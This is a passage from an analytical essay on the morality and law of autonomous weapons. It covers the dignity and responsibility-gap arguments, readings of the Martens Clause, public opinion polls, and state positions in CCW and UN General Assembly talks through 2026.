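In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins (2020) try to repair the argument by asking why a soldier who kills an enemy in battle does not wrong him. They answer that the two have, in effect, an agreement. Everyone starts with a right not to be killed by others. By taking on the role of soldier, a person gives up part of that right towards enemy soldiers, who give up the same towards him. He keeps it against everyone else, which is why a civilian who shoots him usually does wrong.

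A person can give up a right in this way only to someone capable of holding duties. The recipient must understand what a life is worth, which Skerker and colleagues think requires having a life of one's own to value and lose. A machine has no such life, so no soldier has given it permission to target him. The officer has permission to kill but cannot transfer it, just as an accountant with permission to read a client's papers cannot send them to another firm. An army that sent trained dogs or children to kill would wrong its victims for the same reason.

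This version accounts for the frightened soldier, because it requires only that he be able to act for moral reasons, whether or not he does. It also accounts for a missile officer on a submarine, who never sees his victims but can grasp what he is doing to them.

The agreement is hypothetical, though, and soldiers might not agree to these terms. A soldier might well prefer to let enemy officers use any weapon that reliably spares people who surrender. Skerker and colleagues would answer that the officer no longer does the targeting, since the machine selects the target, and that step falls between the officer's action and the death.

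But they also grant that this is not true of unsophisticated weapons, which are only the means by which the officer kills. The munition in the valley, which matches a warm shape and a long object, is surely unsophisticated. The argument is therefore an awkward basis for a treaty, because it seems to exempt crude weapons and condemn an advanced one that complies with the law of war better than soldiers do. Skerker and colleagues aim only to explain why many people find these weapons grotesque, and take no position on whether the objection outweighs the lives the weapons might save.

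### Soldiers as they are

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thought machines could behave better than soldiers. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) he proposed an "ethical governor", a program that translates IHL and the rules of engagement into constraints and blocks any action they forbid. He also expected robots to make fewer mistakes because they could risk being destroyed where a soldier would not. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* stresses that Arkin's standard was the average soldier, not moral perfection. Arkin drew on a US Army survey of soldiers who had served in Iraq, which Schieman notes recorded permissive attitudes towards abuse and torture.

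Heller adds evidence from decades of psychological research. He argues that critics compare the machine with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and controls his fear and anger. Real soldiers, he says, are biased, tired and frightened, and training cannot fix this because no exercise can reproduce the fear of death. Heller would allow an autonomous weapon only in situations where it can follow IHL at least as well as human soldiers, and he puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use it. He thinks machines may pass this test soon at sea or in the air, but that in close fighting in dense cities it may take decades or never happen.

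Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, object that Heller treats human beings as irredeemably flawed and war as an engineering problem. They also doubt his optimism about these systems, which developers often build and test on limited or unsuitable data. The lawyer Marta Bo adds that nobody can compare error rates in targeting without statistics on human errors, which are lacking. Heller replies that his critics have produced no evidence that soldiers can overcome their biases. His argument is the stronger one on human weakness, but Bo's point is a serious problem for him, because a state cannot meet his burden of proof without error rates for both humans and machines.

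Asaro objects instead that Arkin and Heller compare a machine alone with a soldier alone. Remote control already keeps the operator out of danger, which removes much of the fear. A program that is good at recognising civilians can advise the operator. One could even attach Arkin's governor to a weapon that a person fires, so that the program could block a strike but never start one. Asaro's duty allows this because it concerns only who initiates force. The proposal doesn't work when a person has no time to act, as with an incoming missile, and it would help less if people simply accepted whatever the program suggested.

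Kahn's alternative to prohibition would let a weapon kill without a person judging each killing, if it acts as a responsible combatant would: the attack must be militarily necessary, distinguish combatants from civilians, not target civilians, and minimize incidental harm to them. Skerker and colleagues reject this kind of test. In their view, a person and a machine that carry out the same strike, with the same expected civilian deaths, are not performing the same action. Even if so, it is hard to see why this difference should matter more to the civilians than how many of them die.

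The two positions also lead to different policies. Asaro would ban the weapons before they spread, whereas Kahn thinks that dignity requires more research into them, because they might one day protect civilians better than soldiers can. Kahn admitted in 2022 that one could expect them to do so consistently in few contexts, if any.

### The people in whose name an army kills

Heyns extended the dignity argument to the side that uses force, including the public in whose name it fights. According to Perišić, Heyns held that people lose their moral agency when they hand life-and-death decisions to machines, and that this threatens their own dignity as well as the victim's.

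*Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous violence dehumanises the people who dispense it, because official authorisation and routine wear away their moral restraint. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) predicts "moral deskilling". Soldiers acquire military virtues by practising them, so they may largely lose those virtues if machines take over the decisions. The harm could be serious, but this argument, like the fear that commanders will come to see their enemies as vermin, is a prediction about consequences.

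Heyns's argument is less convincing as a claim about duty. An officer who launches a munition is still a moral agent, and others can blame the officer for the launch. The argument also has an uncomfortable implication in the village, where the brigade would let five more civilians die partly to preserve its own moral agency.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when someone suffers a harm for which no one can fairly be blamed. Suppose the man was a farmer, and the munition's software had learned from its training data to classify irrigation pipes as mortar tubes. The engineers tested the software properly, the commander followed the manual, and no one can sensibly blame the munition itself.

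In the 2007 article *Killer Robots*, Sparrow argues that an army may wage war only if people can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes. If a weapon is autonomous enough, neither its programmer nor its commander controls what it does, so it would be unfair to hold either of them responsible. Sparrow concludes that the army may not use such a weapon.

Leveringhaus thinks this excuses the commander too easily. Someone who launches a weapon knowing it may behave unpredictably has chosen to impose that risk on others, and can be blamed if the choice was reckless. Armies can also make someone responsible in advance for supervising the weapon. And states can pay for wrongful deaths even when no superior is at fault. The United States compensated the families of Afghan civilians whom Staff Sergeant Robert Bales shot after leaving his base without permission.

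Some philosophers question the premise about responsibility. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question. Purves and colleagues ask why it should matter that nobody could be blamed for a weapon's mistakes if the weapon never made any.

Skerker and colleagues treat the gap as a symptom of the problem they object to. If nobody is responsible for a death, they argue, then whatever caused it was not something to which the victim could have given up his rights. But someone can be responsible for a death that nobody judged. If a government made commanders legally liable for every death their munitions cause, someone would answer for the man in the valley, but still nobody would have considered him. People can also judge carefully without anyone being to blame. An analyst and a commander might study his case for an hour and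 kill an innocent farmer because of phone data they had every reason to trust, and perhaps nobody would deserve blame.

The responsibility gap is a separate argument from dignity, and a weaker basis for a ban, because better liability rules could narrow the gap. But it does support a demand on designers. Asaro argues that people who lack time or information are less responsible for what they decide, so it is irresponsible to build a system that leaves them without either. This applies to software that suggests targets as much as to a weapon.

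### This person, this kind of target, or this operation

Writers who agree that human judgment is required often disagree about what the human must judge. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017), in *The Ethical and Legal Case Against Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, observe that some deontological arguments support especially restrictive interpretations of "meaningful human control". The most restrictive interpretation requires someone to judge the particular person targeted. Asaro asks for a considered decision about the lives at stake in every use of force, and Heyns's "decide afresh" seems to mean the same.

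By that standard, the brigade may not launch the autonomous munition at all. In the supervised version, the brigade complies if the operator looks at the man and decides that he should die, but not if she merely lets the countdown run out. With the ranked list, the brigade complies if the commander considers the evidence about this man, which ten seconds would probably not allow. The standard extends easily to decision-support systems, since it applies whenever software gives someone a name to approve.

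Requiring a human to judge each killing could also condemn ordinary artillery, whose crews rarely know whom they will hit. A supporter could reply that people must judge the person whenever this is feasible. A gun crew cannot see its victims, but the munition's sensors detected the man and someone could have looked at him, so the brigade passed up a chance to judge him. This reply fits Leveringhaus's point about the chance to refuse, but it makes the duty depend on circumstances. If the enemy jammed the video link, the brigade could argue that judging the man was no longer feasible, and Heyns is unlikely to have intended such an exception.

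For Heller, a human decision about the kind of target is enough. The commander who launched the munition made that decision, and it was a good one if the evidence supported the profile and few farmers were likely to match it. On this view, the operator's countdown is a useful safeguard but not a moral requirement.

If the program that ranked the list found a pattern in phone and drone data that nobody can put into words, then the commander has not judged a kind of target and knows only that the program is usually right. The commander would then have to examine the man's case individually. On this view, a munition with a simple target profile could be acceptable while a list with an opaque one was not, because what matters is whether people understand the criteria. A rule on that basis could cover both weapons and decision-support systems.

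The broadest interpretation is that people must judge the operation. A paper from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania treats human control as the structures people create to manage the conduct of war, and rejects any autonomous weapon that does not fit the rules of those structures. All three ways of killing the man could meet this standard if senior officers had planned the operation properly, lawyers had reviewed it and the brigade kept to its limits. A brigade that installed the ranking program and began to approve names without any rules on evidence would not. This interpretation can cover every stage of targeting, including lists that staff drew up weeks before a strike, but it requires little attention to any single death.

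Even on Heller's view, humans must decide what kinds of target to attack, so people can support a limit on opaque criteria without agreeing about dignity. But suppose that everyone understands the list's criteria, the brigade has sound procedures, and the commander still approves the fourth name in ten seconds. To object to that approval in itself, a supporter of the dignity argument must argue that someone has to judge each person, and then explain why the gunners are exempt.

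## Does the Martens Clause forbid autonomous weapons?

A government can dismiss a moral argument more easily than a legal one. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so campaigners turn to the Martens Clause, which protects people in war under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. If those standards have legal force of their own and autonomous weapons violate them, the brigade's munition is already illegal and states do not need to negotiate a ban.

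### From The Hague to the CCW

The clause dates from the 1899 Peace Conference at The Hague, where governments negotiating the laws of land war disagreed about military occupation. According to Human Rights Watch's *Heed the Call* (2018), the great powers wanted a treaty setting out an occupying army's rights and duties, while smaller countries thought the proposed rules gave civilians too little protection. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and law professor, resolved the dispute with a paragraph for the preamble. Under it, until there was "a more complete code of the laws of war", people whom the treaty did not cover would still be protected by international law, as it resulted from the usages of civilized nations, "the laws of humanity, and the requirements of the public conscience". A farmer who took up arms against an occupier could therefore claim some protection even though no article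 of the treaty mentioned him. According to Theodor Meron's *The Humanization of International Law* (2006), the drafters also did not want unforeseen cases "left to the arbitrary judgment of the military commanders".

Scholars disagree about Martens's motives. *The origins, causes and enduring significance of the Martens Clause*, an article giving a Russian view, portrays him as a lifelong humanist. He had argued in his master's thesis that people could later demand as law what they could once only request in the name of humanity. Rotem Giladi, whom Human Rights Watch cites, thinks Martens used humanitarian language to disguise the interests of an expanding Russian empire.

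In 1949 governments put a version of the clause into the Geneva Conventions' articles on withdrawal. Under those articles, whose text is in the ICRC's treaty database, a state that leaves one of the conventions is still bound by the obligations that follow from custom, humanity and public conscience. Additional Protocol I of 1977 moved the clause from the preamble to the first article and applied it to "civilians and combatants" in any case that treaties don't cover. The ICRC's commentary on the protocol explains that no code of law can be complete, and that the clause's principles should apply to new situations and technology.

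The preamble to the CCW repeats the 1977 wording almost exactly, so the governments discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva are working under a treaty that contains the clause, although a preamble does not create binding rules by itself. The ICRC's online casebook describes the clause as a customary rule of general application, which matters for countries that never joined Additional Protocol I, such as the United States. Lawyers still want the clause in new treaties. *Martens Clause* (2025), a note by a study group of the American Branch of the International Law Association (ABILA), proposes adding it to a planned convention on crimes against humanity.

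### Three readings

Lawyers disagree about what the clause does, though few doubt that it is valid. Sparrow, who made the argument about contempt, sorts the interpretations into narrow, moderate and broad in *Ethics as a Source of Law* (ICRC blog, 2017).

On the narrow reading, which powerful states usually prefer, the clause is a reminder that customary law still applies where no treaty does. Customary law consists of the practices states generally follow because they believe the law requires them. A lawyer arguing that autonomous weapons are illegal would therefore need a customary rule against them, and none exists. Many navies rely on such weapons to shoot down missiles, and governments including the United States and Israel have opposed a ban. General customary rules such as distinction and proportionality apply to the brigade's munition as they do to a rifle.

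Human Rights Watch objects that this reading makes "humanity" and "public conscience" redundant, when lawyers should normally give every term in a treaty a meaning. Meron concedes that a reminder about custom may state the obvious, but he still finds it useful because armies at war are tempted to read their obligations as narrowly as possible.

The moderate reading treats the clause as a guide to interpreting other rules. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese defended it in *The Martens Clause: Half a Loaf or Simply Pie in the Sky?* (2000). He argued that if a rule is in doubt, lawyers should interpret it in line with general standards of humanity and the demands of public conscience. In January 2000, Cassese also presided over the Kupreškić judgment at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Meron's *The Martens Clause, Principles of Humanity, and Dictates of Public Conscience* (2000) quotes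 the main passage. The judges held that courts must refer to humanity and public conscience whenever a rule is not "sufficiently rigorous or precise", but denied that these are "independent sources of international law", because state practice shows otherwise. They suggested, for instance, that a series of attacks might be unlawful because of its cumulative effect on civilians, even if the legality of each attack alone was unclear.

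This reading could matter in the valley because the law requires the brigade to do everything feasible to check its target, but does not specify whether a match on the munition's sensors is enough. If a video link was available, a court could use the clause to conclude that someone should have looked at the man. It could not use the clause to create a rule that only humans may select targets, because there is no existing rule on that subject to clarify.

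On the broad reading, humanity and public conscience are independent sources of law, and a weapon that conflicts with either is illegal even if no treaty or custom forbids it. Human rights organisations often prefer this view, and it has some support in case law. In the Krupp case of 1948, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg called the clause "much more than a pious declaration" and a "legal yardstick" for cases that the treaties did not cover. But courts have usually relied on the clause alongside other law. Meron notes that in Altstötter, another Nuremberg case, the tribunal used it as additional authority for the view that deporting people from occupied territory was already a crime under custom.

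The clause's wording provides another argument for the broad reading. The 1899 version refers to "usages", meaning habits that are not yet law, which could combine with humanity and conscience to produce law. The 1977 version replaces "usages" with "established custom", which is already law. Meron thinks this change damaged the logic of the clause, because it now lists existing law among the things that produce law. Supporters of the broad reading can use this flaw to argue that if custom is enough by itself to make a rule, then humanity and conscience, which appear in the same list, should be enough too.

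### The nuclear weapons opinion

The International Court of Justice had a chance to choose between these readings in 1996, when it advised the UN General Assembly on whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. No treaty banned them outright, so some governments relied on the Martens Clause.

Among the nuclear powers, Russia argued that the clause was redundant because the treaties of 1949 and 1977 had supplied the complete code that the drafters of 1899 were waiting for. Britain accepted that a weapon is not lawful just because no treaty bans it, but said that anyone who thinks it unlawful must point to a customary rule. The United States insisted that the clause cannot turn public opinion into customary law. Australia, by contrast, told the Court that even if nuclear weapons had been compatible with humanity and public conscience in the past, they might no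 longer be.

The Court found that the clause's "continuing existence and applicability is not to be doubted", rejecting the Russian argument. It also called the clause an effective way to deal with the rapid evolution of military technology. But it did not use the clause to outlaw nuclear weapons. It found their use "scarcely reconcilable" with the law of armed conflict, yet could not conclude that every use would break that law, and left open the extreme case in which a state's survival is at stake. Meron thinks the context shows that the judges were measuring nuclear weapons against the rules on distinction and unnecessary suffering, not against humanity or public conscience as such.

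Two dissenting judges went further. Mohamed Shahabuddeen argued that the clause authorizes treating humanity and public conscience as principles of international law, whose content depends on changing conditions, including "the outlook and tolerance levels of the international community". He based part of his case on the Hague conference, where, as Ticehurst (1997) explains in *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict*, a delegate dropped his opposition to the disputed articles once Martens made his declaration. Shahabuddeen inferred that the delegate believed the clause provided the protection that the articles did not, and no one at the conference contradicted the delegate. A mere reminder about custom would hardly have satisfied the delegate. Christopher Weeramantry, the other dissenter, argued that there are general humanitarian principles beyond the express prohibitions, and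 that the growth of human rights since 1945 must affect what public conscience demands.

Shahabuddeen's account of 1899 is persuasive, and it counts against the narrow reading. But the Court's opinion is discouraging for anyone who hopes to ban autonomous weapons through the clause alone. The Court would not declare every use of nuclear weapons unlawful, even though one can kill hundreds of thousands of people and the public had campaigned against them for decades. It is therefore unlikely to declare every use of a munition that kills one man on a track unlawful. Campaigners could reply that several powerful states had built their defence on nuclear deterrence, and that no government depends as heavily on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. This may make states more willing to agree to a treaty, but it does not change what the clause means.

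### The case in *Heed the Call*

*Heed the Call*, published by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic in August 2018, remains the most detailed attempt to apply the clause to autonomous weapons. It first argues that the clause applies because existing treaties do not cover these weapons. IHL addresses them only in general terms, and the drafters of the Geneva Conventions could not have imagined them.

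*Heed the Call* then divides the principles of humanity into two requirements. The first is humane treatment, which requires compassion as the motive to reduce harm and legal and ethical judgment as the means. A machine cannot suffer, so it cannot share in anyone else's suffering, and its programmers cannot foresee every situation it will meet. The second requirement is respect for human life and dignity. Respect for life means killing as few people as possible. The report cites a former US Army Ranger who found that soldiers have an intense resistance to killing, which a machine lacks. Respect for dignity means understanding what a life is worth before ending it, which is the argument Heyns made.

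Human Rights Watch assesses the public conscience by looking at opinion polls, statements by experts and the positions of governments. By 2018, 26 states supported a ban and more than 100 wanted some legally binding instrument. Almost every state that spoke at the CCW meeting in April that year stressed the need for human control over force. Human Rights Watch considers requiring human control equivalent to banning weapons that lack it, so it treats these statements as evidence that the public conscience is against autonomous weapons.

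*Heed the Call* states that autonomous weapons would contravene the Martens Clause, but it still asks states to adopt a treaty. It accepts that lawyers disagree about the clause's legal force, and claims that, at a minimum, states must take humanity and public conscience into account. The argument for a treaty can therefore hold even if the broad reading of the clause is wrong.

### Where the argument is weak

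In *"Out of the Loop"* (2013), written with Jeffrey Thurnher, the American law professor Michael Schmitt treats the clause as a fail-safe for gaps in the law, and sees few gaps left. The general rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every weapon, and treaties cover some particular ones, such as mines, cluster munitions and incendiary weapons. Human Rights Watch replies that none of this law is specific to autonomous weapons. That test seems too broad, because every new weapon would then count as a gap until it had its own treaty. But Schmitt's answer is incomplete too, because existing law covers whom a weapon may kill and how much harm it may cause to others, but does not directly address the campaigners' concern, which is whether a person must make the decision.

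The claims about humanity also have problems. In a footnote, Human Rights Watch classes both human beings and autonomous weapons as "actors" that must comply with the clause, but the duties of IHL fall on people. If the commander is the one who must act humanely, the weapon's lack of compassion is no more a breach of the clause than a shell's, and the question is whether launching the weapon was inhumane. Much of the law that *Heed the Call* cites on humane treatment also concerns people whom an enemy already holds or has put out of action, such as prisoners and the wounded. An army owes them care that it does not owe to a fighter it may lawfully kill.

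The part about dignity has the same problems as the dignity argument. On the ICRC's blog, Pop points out a problem with one possible defense of that argument. If dignity is the high rank of human beings, so that it is degrading for anything of lower rank to kill them, then a virus or an animal that kills someone also violates their dignity.

Respect for life could even be a reason to use the machines. In the village, soldiers would probably kill more civilians than the machines would, so a commander who wanted to kill as few people as possible would send the machines. Human Rights Watch assumes that the machines would be worse at protecting life, which was reasonable in 2018 and may still be true in cities. But that depends on the technology. If the assumption proved false, respect for life would be a reason to use the machines and respect for dignity a reason not to, though both belong to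 the same legal principle.

Governments that agree on "human control" may also mean different things by it. A government may mean that someone must judge each person targeted or, as Heller does, only each kind of target, a requirement that an autonomous weapon can meet. Dozens of delegations have endorsed the phrase, but none has defined it, so they may not all be condemning the same weapon.

Finally, the principles of humanity, like the dignity argument, give little basis for condemning autonomous weapons that only shoot down missiles. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) distinguishes weapons by their targets. It suggests that ethical concerns may rule out anti-personnel autonomous weapons, and may limit those aimed at objects, depending on how much destroying the object would endanger people.

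### What the United States and Russia say

At the CCW's expert meeting in April 2015, the United States denied that the Martens Clause by itself "prohibits any particular weapon", let alone one that nobody had yet built. It accepted that humanity and public conscience offer a "relevant and important paradigm" for discussing the ethics of automation in war. In the US view, which is close to the position it took before the International Court of Justice, governments may discuss the clause when they decide what law to make, but the clause is not itself a source of law. An earlier US Army publication more bluntly described such broad phrases as in reality "a reliance upon moral law and public opinion".

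Russia's position appears to have changed. It called the clause redundant in the nuclear weapons case, but at the same 2015 meeting it described the clause as "an integral part of customary international law". In 2013, at the UN Human Rights Council, it had also warned that autonomous weapons could have serious implications for the foundations of society. These statements commit Russia to little, because if the clause is part of custom but only reminds states that custom applies, a government can praise it and still deny that it forbids anything.

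Other governments do cite the clause in opposing autonomous weapons. Brazil called it a "keystone" of international humanitarian law in 2014, and in 2018 the African Group said it was "against public conscience" to let machines decide who lives or dies. But the states that would have to give up the most do not accept the broad reading, and their refusal is a serious obstacle to treating that reading as law.

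### What the polls found

Shahabuddeen's "tolerance levels" can in principle be measured, and several organisations have tried. Human Rights Watch relies on the first four polls below. Ipsos conducted the last one for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

| Poll | People asked | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charli Carpenter, 2013 | 1,000 Americans, nationally representative online sample | The "trend toward using" completely autonomous weapons | 55% opposed |
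| Open Roboethics Initiative, 2015 | More than 1,000 people from 54 countries | Developing and using lethal autonomous weapons | 56% opposed |
| Ipsos, 2017 | 11,500 people in 25 countries | Using autonomous weapons, whose "strategic, legal and moral implications" the UN was reviewing | 56% opposed |
| Belgian national poll, 2018 | About 1,000 Belgians | Whether Belgium should support efforts to ban fully autonomous weapons | 60% agreed, 23% disagreed |
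| Ipsos, 2021 | Adults in 28 countries | Using lethal autonomous weapons | 61% opposed |

The results fairly consistently show clear but not overwhelming majorities against the weapons. Carpenter, a political scientist, varied her wording between "robotic weapons" and "lethal robots" to see whether this affected the answers. She found similar levels of opposition among men and women, young and old, and left and right. Opposition reached 73 per cent among active-duty military personnel, though her sample of 1,000 Americans probably included few of them.

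Differences between countries are larger. In the 2017 Ipsos poll, 69 per cent of Russians opposed the weapons, more than in any other country. In India 60 per cent were in favour, as were 47 per cent in China and 34 per cent in the United States. India and China together hold more than a third of the world's population, so if everyone's opinion counted equally, the majority against the weapons might shrink or disappear.

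Some polls also asked for reasons. In the 2015 survey, 34 per cent of all respondents, or about six in ten opponents, said they rejected the weapons because humans should always make life-and-death decisions. Fewer people mentioned unreliability, proliferation or a lack of accountability. In the 2021 poll, 66 per cent of opponents, or about 40 per cent of all respondents, agreed that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill". These answers are the best polling evidence for the dignity argument, and for Sparrow's claim that people share an understanding of what is disrespectful. But ticking "moral line" on a list does not show whether someone would still object to a machine that killed fewer civilians than soldiers do.

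### How far the answers shift

Experiments can test this by giving people different information before they answer. Michael Horowitz ran two such experiments with American respondents in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), partly to examine the claim that public opposition makes autonomous weapons illegal under the Martens Clause. He argued that earlier polls had asked about the weapons without giving context. When he told people that other countries or armed groups were developing them, support for developing them rose significantly. People also became much more willing to use the weapons if doing so would protect American troops.

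Neither change requires anyone to abandon the dignity argument. Someone can believe autonomous weapons are wrong and still want their country to have them if its enemies do, or think that saving soldiers outweighs the wrong. But a conscience that people set aside when their own side is in danger is a poor basis for a rule of war, which has to hold in exactly that situation.

In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka more directly tested three possible explanations for hostility among a large sample of Americans: that the weapons are prone to accidents, that nobody would clearly be responsible for them, and that automated killing is undignified. Attitudes depended significantly on whether people thought the weapons were more error-prone than human-operated ones. They found only limited evidence that people who worried about dignity were more likely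 to oppose the weapons.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2021 poll, unless many people who cite a principle are also swayed by accuracy. That would not be surprising, since people often give a moral reason for a view that also rests on fear of mistakes. The experiment also leaves open that some people object on principle. It covered only Americans, and the average could shift even if a large minority did not change their minds. *Beyond Killer Robots* covers nine countries but did not vary the weapons' performance, so it cannot show whether better performance would change opinion elsewhere. The evidence suggests that most people in most of the countries polled dislike autonomous weapons, that many of them give a moral reason, and that a good part of their opposition would probably weaken if the weapons proved more accurate than soldiers or kept their own troops alive.

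### Is public opinion the same as public conscience?

Even a stable and overwhelming majority might not be what the clause means by "public conscience". Sparrow lists several problems with polls: nobody has a reliable way to sample the whole world, the answers depend on the wording, most respondents know little about weapons they have never seen, and opinion can change so quickly that the law would change from year to year.

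A more basic problem, Meron argues, is that the public can be wrong. Under Slobodan Milošević, many Serbs at least tacitly supported harsh measures against Kosovo's Albanians, and anti-Semitism was popular in Europe before the Second World War. If popular approval could make such measures lawful, the clause would endanger the people it is supposed to protect. So "conscience" has to mean more than what most people currently want.

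Human Rights Watch agrees that polls are not sufficient and gives more weight to experts, who have thought about the question for longer. Its examples include an open letter from technology company founders and the protest by more than 3,000 Google employees against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to process drone footage. The protest was an act of conscience, but Maven was not an autonomous weapon. Sparrow is wary of experts because those who know most about new weapons often come from the countries developing them and have close ties to the military. Experts who join a campaign are not a neutral sample either.

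Sparrow distinguishes "the conscience of the public", which is a sum of opinions, from "the public conscience", which is the conclusion of open debate among people with many different perspectives. He argues that debate moves participants away from narrow self-interest because they have to give reasons that others can accept. A poll can inform this debate but can't establish its conclusion. This is the most plausible interpretation of the phrase, and it explains why a racist majority would not count. But it makes the clause difficult to use against a particular weapon, because someone has to judge when the debate has been open enough and what its conclusion is. Sparrow does not claim that the public conscience has condemned autonomous weapons. Governments, philosophers and campaigners have argued about them since 2013, and informed people still disagree about the central moral question.

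Public opinion can also work through governments. Meron gives the example of the 1998 conference that created the International Criminal Court. Public feeling was so strong that delegates made it a war crime to recruit children as soldiers, although state practice gave the rule only weak support. Opinion changed the law there by persuading governments to adopt a text, and a poll of citizens would not have been enough to convict anyone.

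### What the clause can do without a new treaty

The moderate reading has the best support. It gives the words "humanity" and "public conscience" some effect, and unlike the broad reading, it does not depend on a claim that judges and powerful states have rejected. Meron, who is sympathetic to the clause, thinks that except in extreme cases it cannot make a weapon illegal by itself, especially when states disagree about the weapon, as they plainly do about autonomous weapons.

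The clause rules out the common defence that an army may use autonomous weapons as it likes because no treaty mentions them. The army must still comply with customary law, and where the rules are vague it should resolve the doubt in favour of humanity. If the brigade had a working video link and someone free to watch it, it could hardly argue that it did "everything feasible" by leaving the check to a heat sensor. This gives some legal support to the view that people must judge a target whenever they can. That support disappears if the enemy jams the link, and it weakens if the sensor distinguishes farmers from fighters better than the operator does.

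Additional Protocol I also requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful, and the ICRC, in its guide to these reviews, tells states to consider the clause. A reviewer could cite the clause to reject an anti-personnel munition, or to approve it only with a human check. But each government reviews its own weapons, and a government that holds the narrow reading will look for a customary rule, find none and approve the munition.

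The Martens Clause has had more influence on people who write treaties, including those who banned blinding lasers in 1995. Meron says it helps decision-makers who already have some legal basis for a more humane position and need a reason to take the next step. Governments that want to stop armies from letting machines choose human targets will have to prohibit this themselves. Until they do, a commander who launches a munition that chooses its own targets does not break the law merely because no person chose the target, provided the commander takes proper precautions and uses it where it can tell fighters from civilians.

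## What have states accepted of the argument?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014. They now agree that the law of war applies to these weapons and that people, not machines, are accountable for their use. They have not agreed that letting a machine choose whom to kill violates human dignity. Resolutions that need only a majority vote still mention ethics, but references to it grew weaker and then disappeared in the texts that every government has to accept.

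### From the first meetings to the guiding principles

The CCW's members took up autonomous weapons in 2013, the year of Heyns's report. According to Digital Watch, they told their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts "in the context of the objectives and purposes of the Convention". The meeting, in May 2014, included a session on ethics and sociology, and Heyns spoke at it. The Holy See made dignity central to its statements in the following years. Governments could listen without much risk because the meetings had no power to negotiate.

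In March 2019 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the GGE that machines able to take lives without human involvement were "morally repugnant" and that international law should prohibit them. The eleven guiding principles that the CCW's members adopted that November are more cautious. An introductory sentence says that international law and "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide the group's work, but none of the principles mentions ethics or dignity. One principle is that the technology should not be described as if it were human, which is hard to reconcile with the campaigners' claim that the machine "decides" who dies.

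The principle closest to the moral argument is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Asaro starts from much the same point but concludes that a person must judge every use of lethal force, which the principle does not require. The commander in the valley could satisfy the principle by launching the munition under proper orders and answering for the result, even though nobody had considered the man it killed.

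### Votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single government can block a resolution. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. The resolution instructed the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to collect views on the weapons from "humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical perspectives". A month earlier, Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had jointly called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross".

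The committee approved a second resolution in 2024 by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, which led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists a session on ethics separate from those on law, humanitarian concerns, security and technology. In November 2025 the vote was 156 to 5, and the United States, which had supported the 2023 resolution, joined Russia in voting against. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a new resolution on 29 October 2026.

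These votes are large but commit governments to little, because Assembly resolutions like these are not binding and a government can vote to hear ethical views without accepting any of them, including the dignity argument. The votes suggest that most governments consider ethics a proper subject for the talks, which is more than the CCW's own texts show.

### What the drafts kept and lost

In 2023 the CCW's members gave the GGE its most specific task so far, which was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its ..." (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the talks went on. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations.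 By August 2026 more than 70 states had said the same, 66 of them CCW members, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

Supporters of the dignity argument could use two passages in the 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). One restates the Martens Clause. The other lists measures that states "should" take to ensure human judgement and control, including a human assessment of legal obligations and "due regard for ethical considerations". The draft neither mentions dignity nor bans anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

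Neither passage would have restrained an army much. The preamble to the CCW already contains the Martens Clause, so governments could repeat it without changing how they interpret it. The phrase about ethics was part of a recommendation, and it didn't specify which considerations count or how much regard is "due", so a commander who thought briefly about the enemy's dignity before launching the munition would arguably have complied.

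The draft also described human judgement and control as a way to ensure that the weapon's use and effects comply with international law. By that reasoning, a sufficiently reliable machine might need very little human judgement. Under the dignity argument, a person must make the decision even if the machine would comply with the law without one.

The provision that went furthest to protect the people these weapons might kill was a recommendation to restrict the weapons to "military objects". Read literally, this would have ruled out aiming them at people, since a soldier is not an object. But its stated purpose was to reduce harm to civilians, and it was later dropped. The chair circulated a draft final report in July 2026, and in August the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objected that the restriction was gone.

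The last session, from 31 August to 4 September, dealt mostly with legal and technical wording. A United Nations transcript from that week, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records delegations discussing whether tests must include "realistic" simulations and whether "traceable" adds anything to "explainable". Britain pointed out that neither term has a distinct legal meaning. In March, delegations were still calling for rules that would uphold ethical standards, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*.

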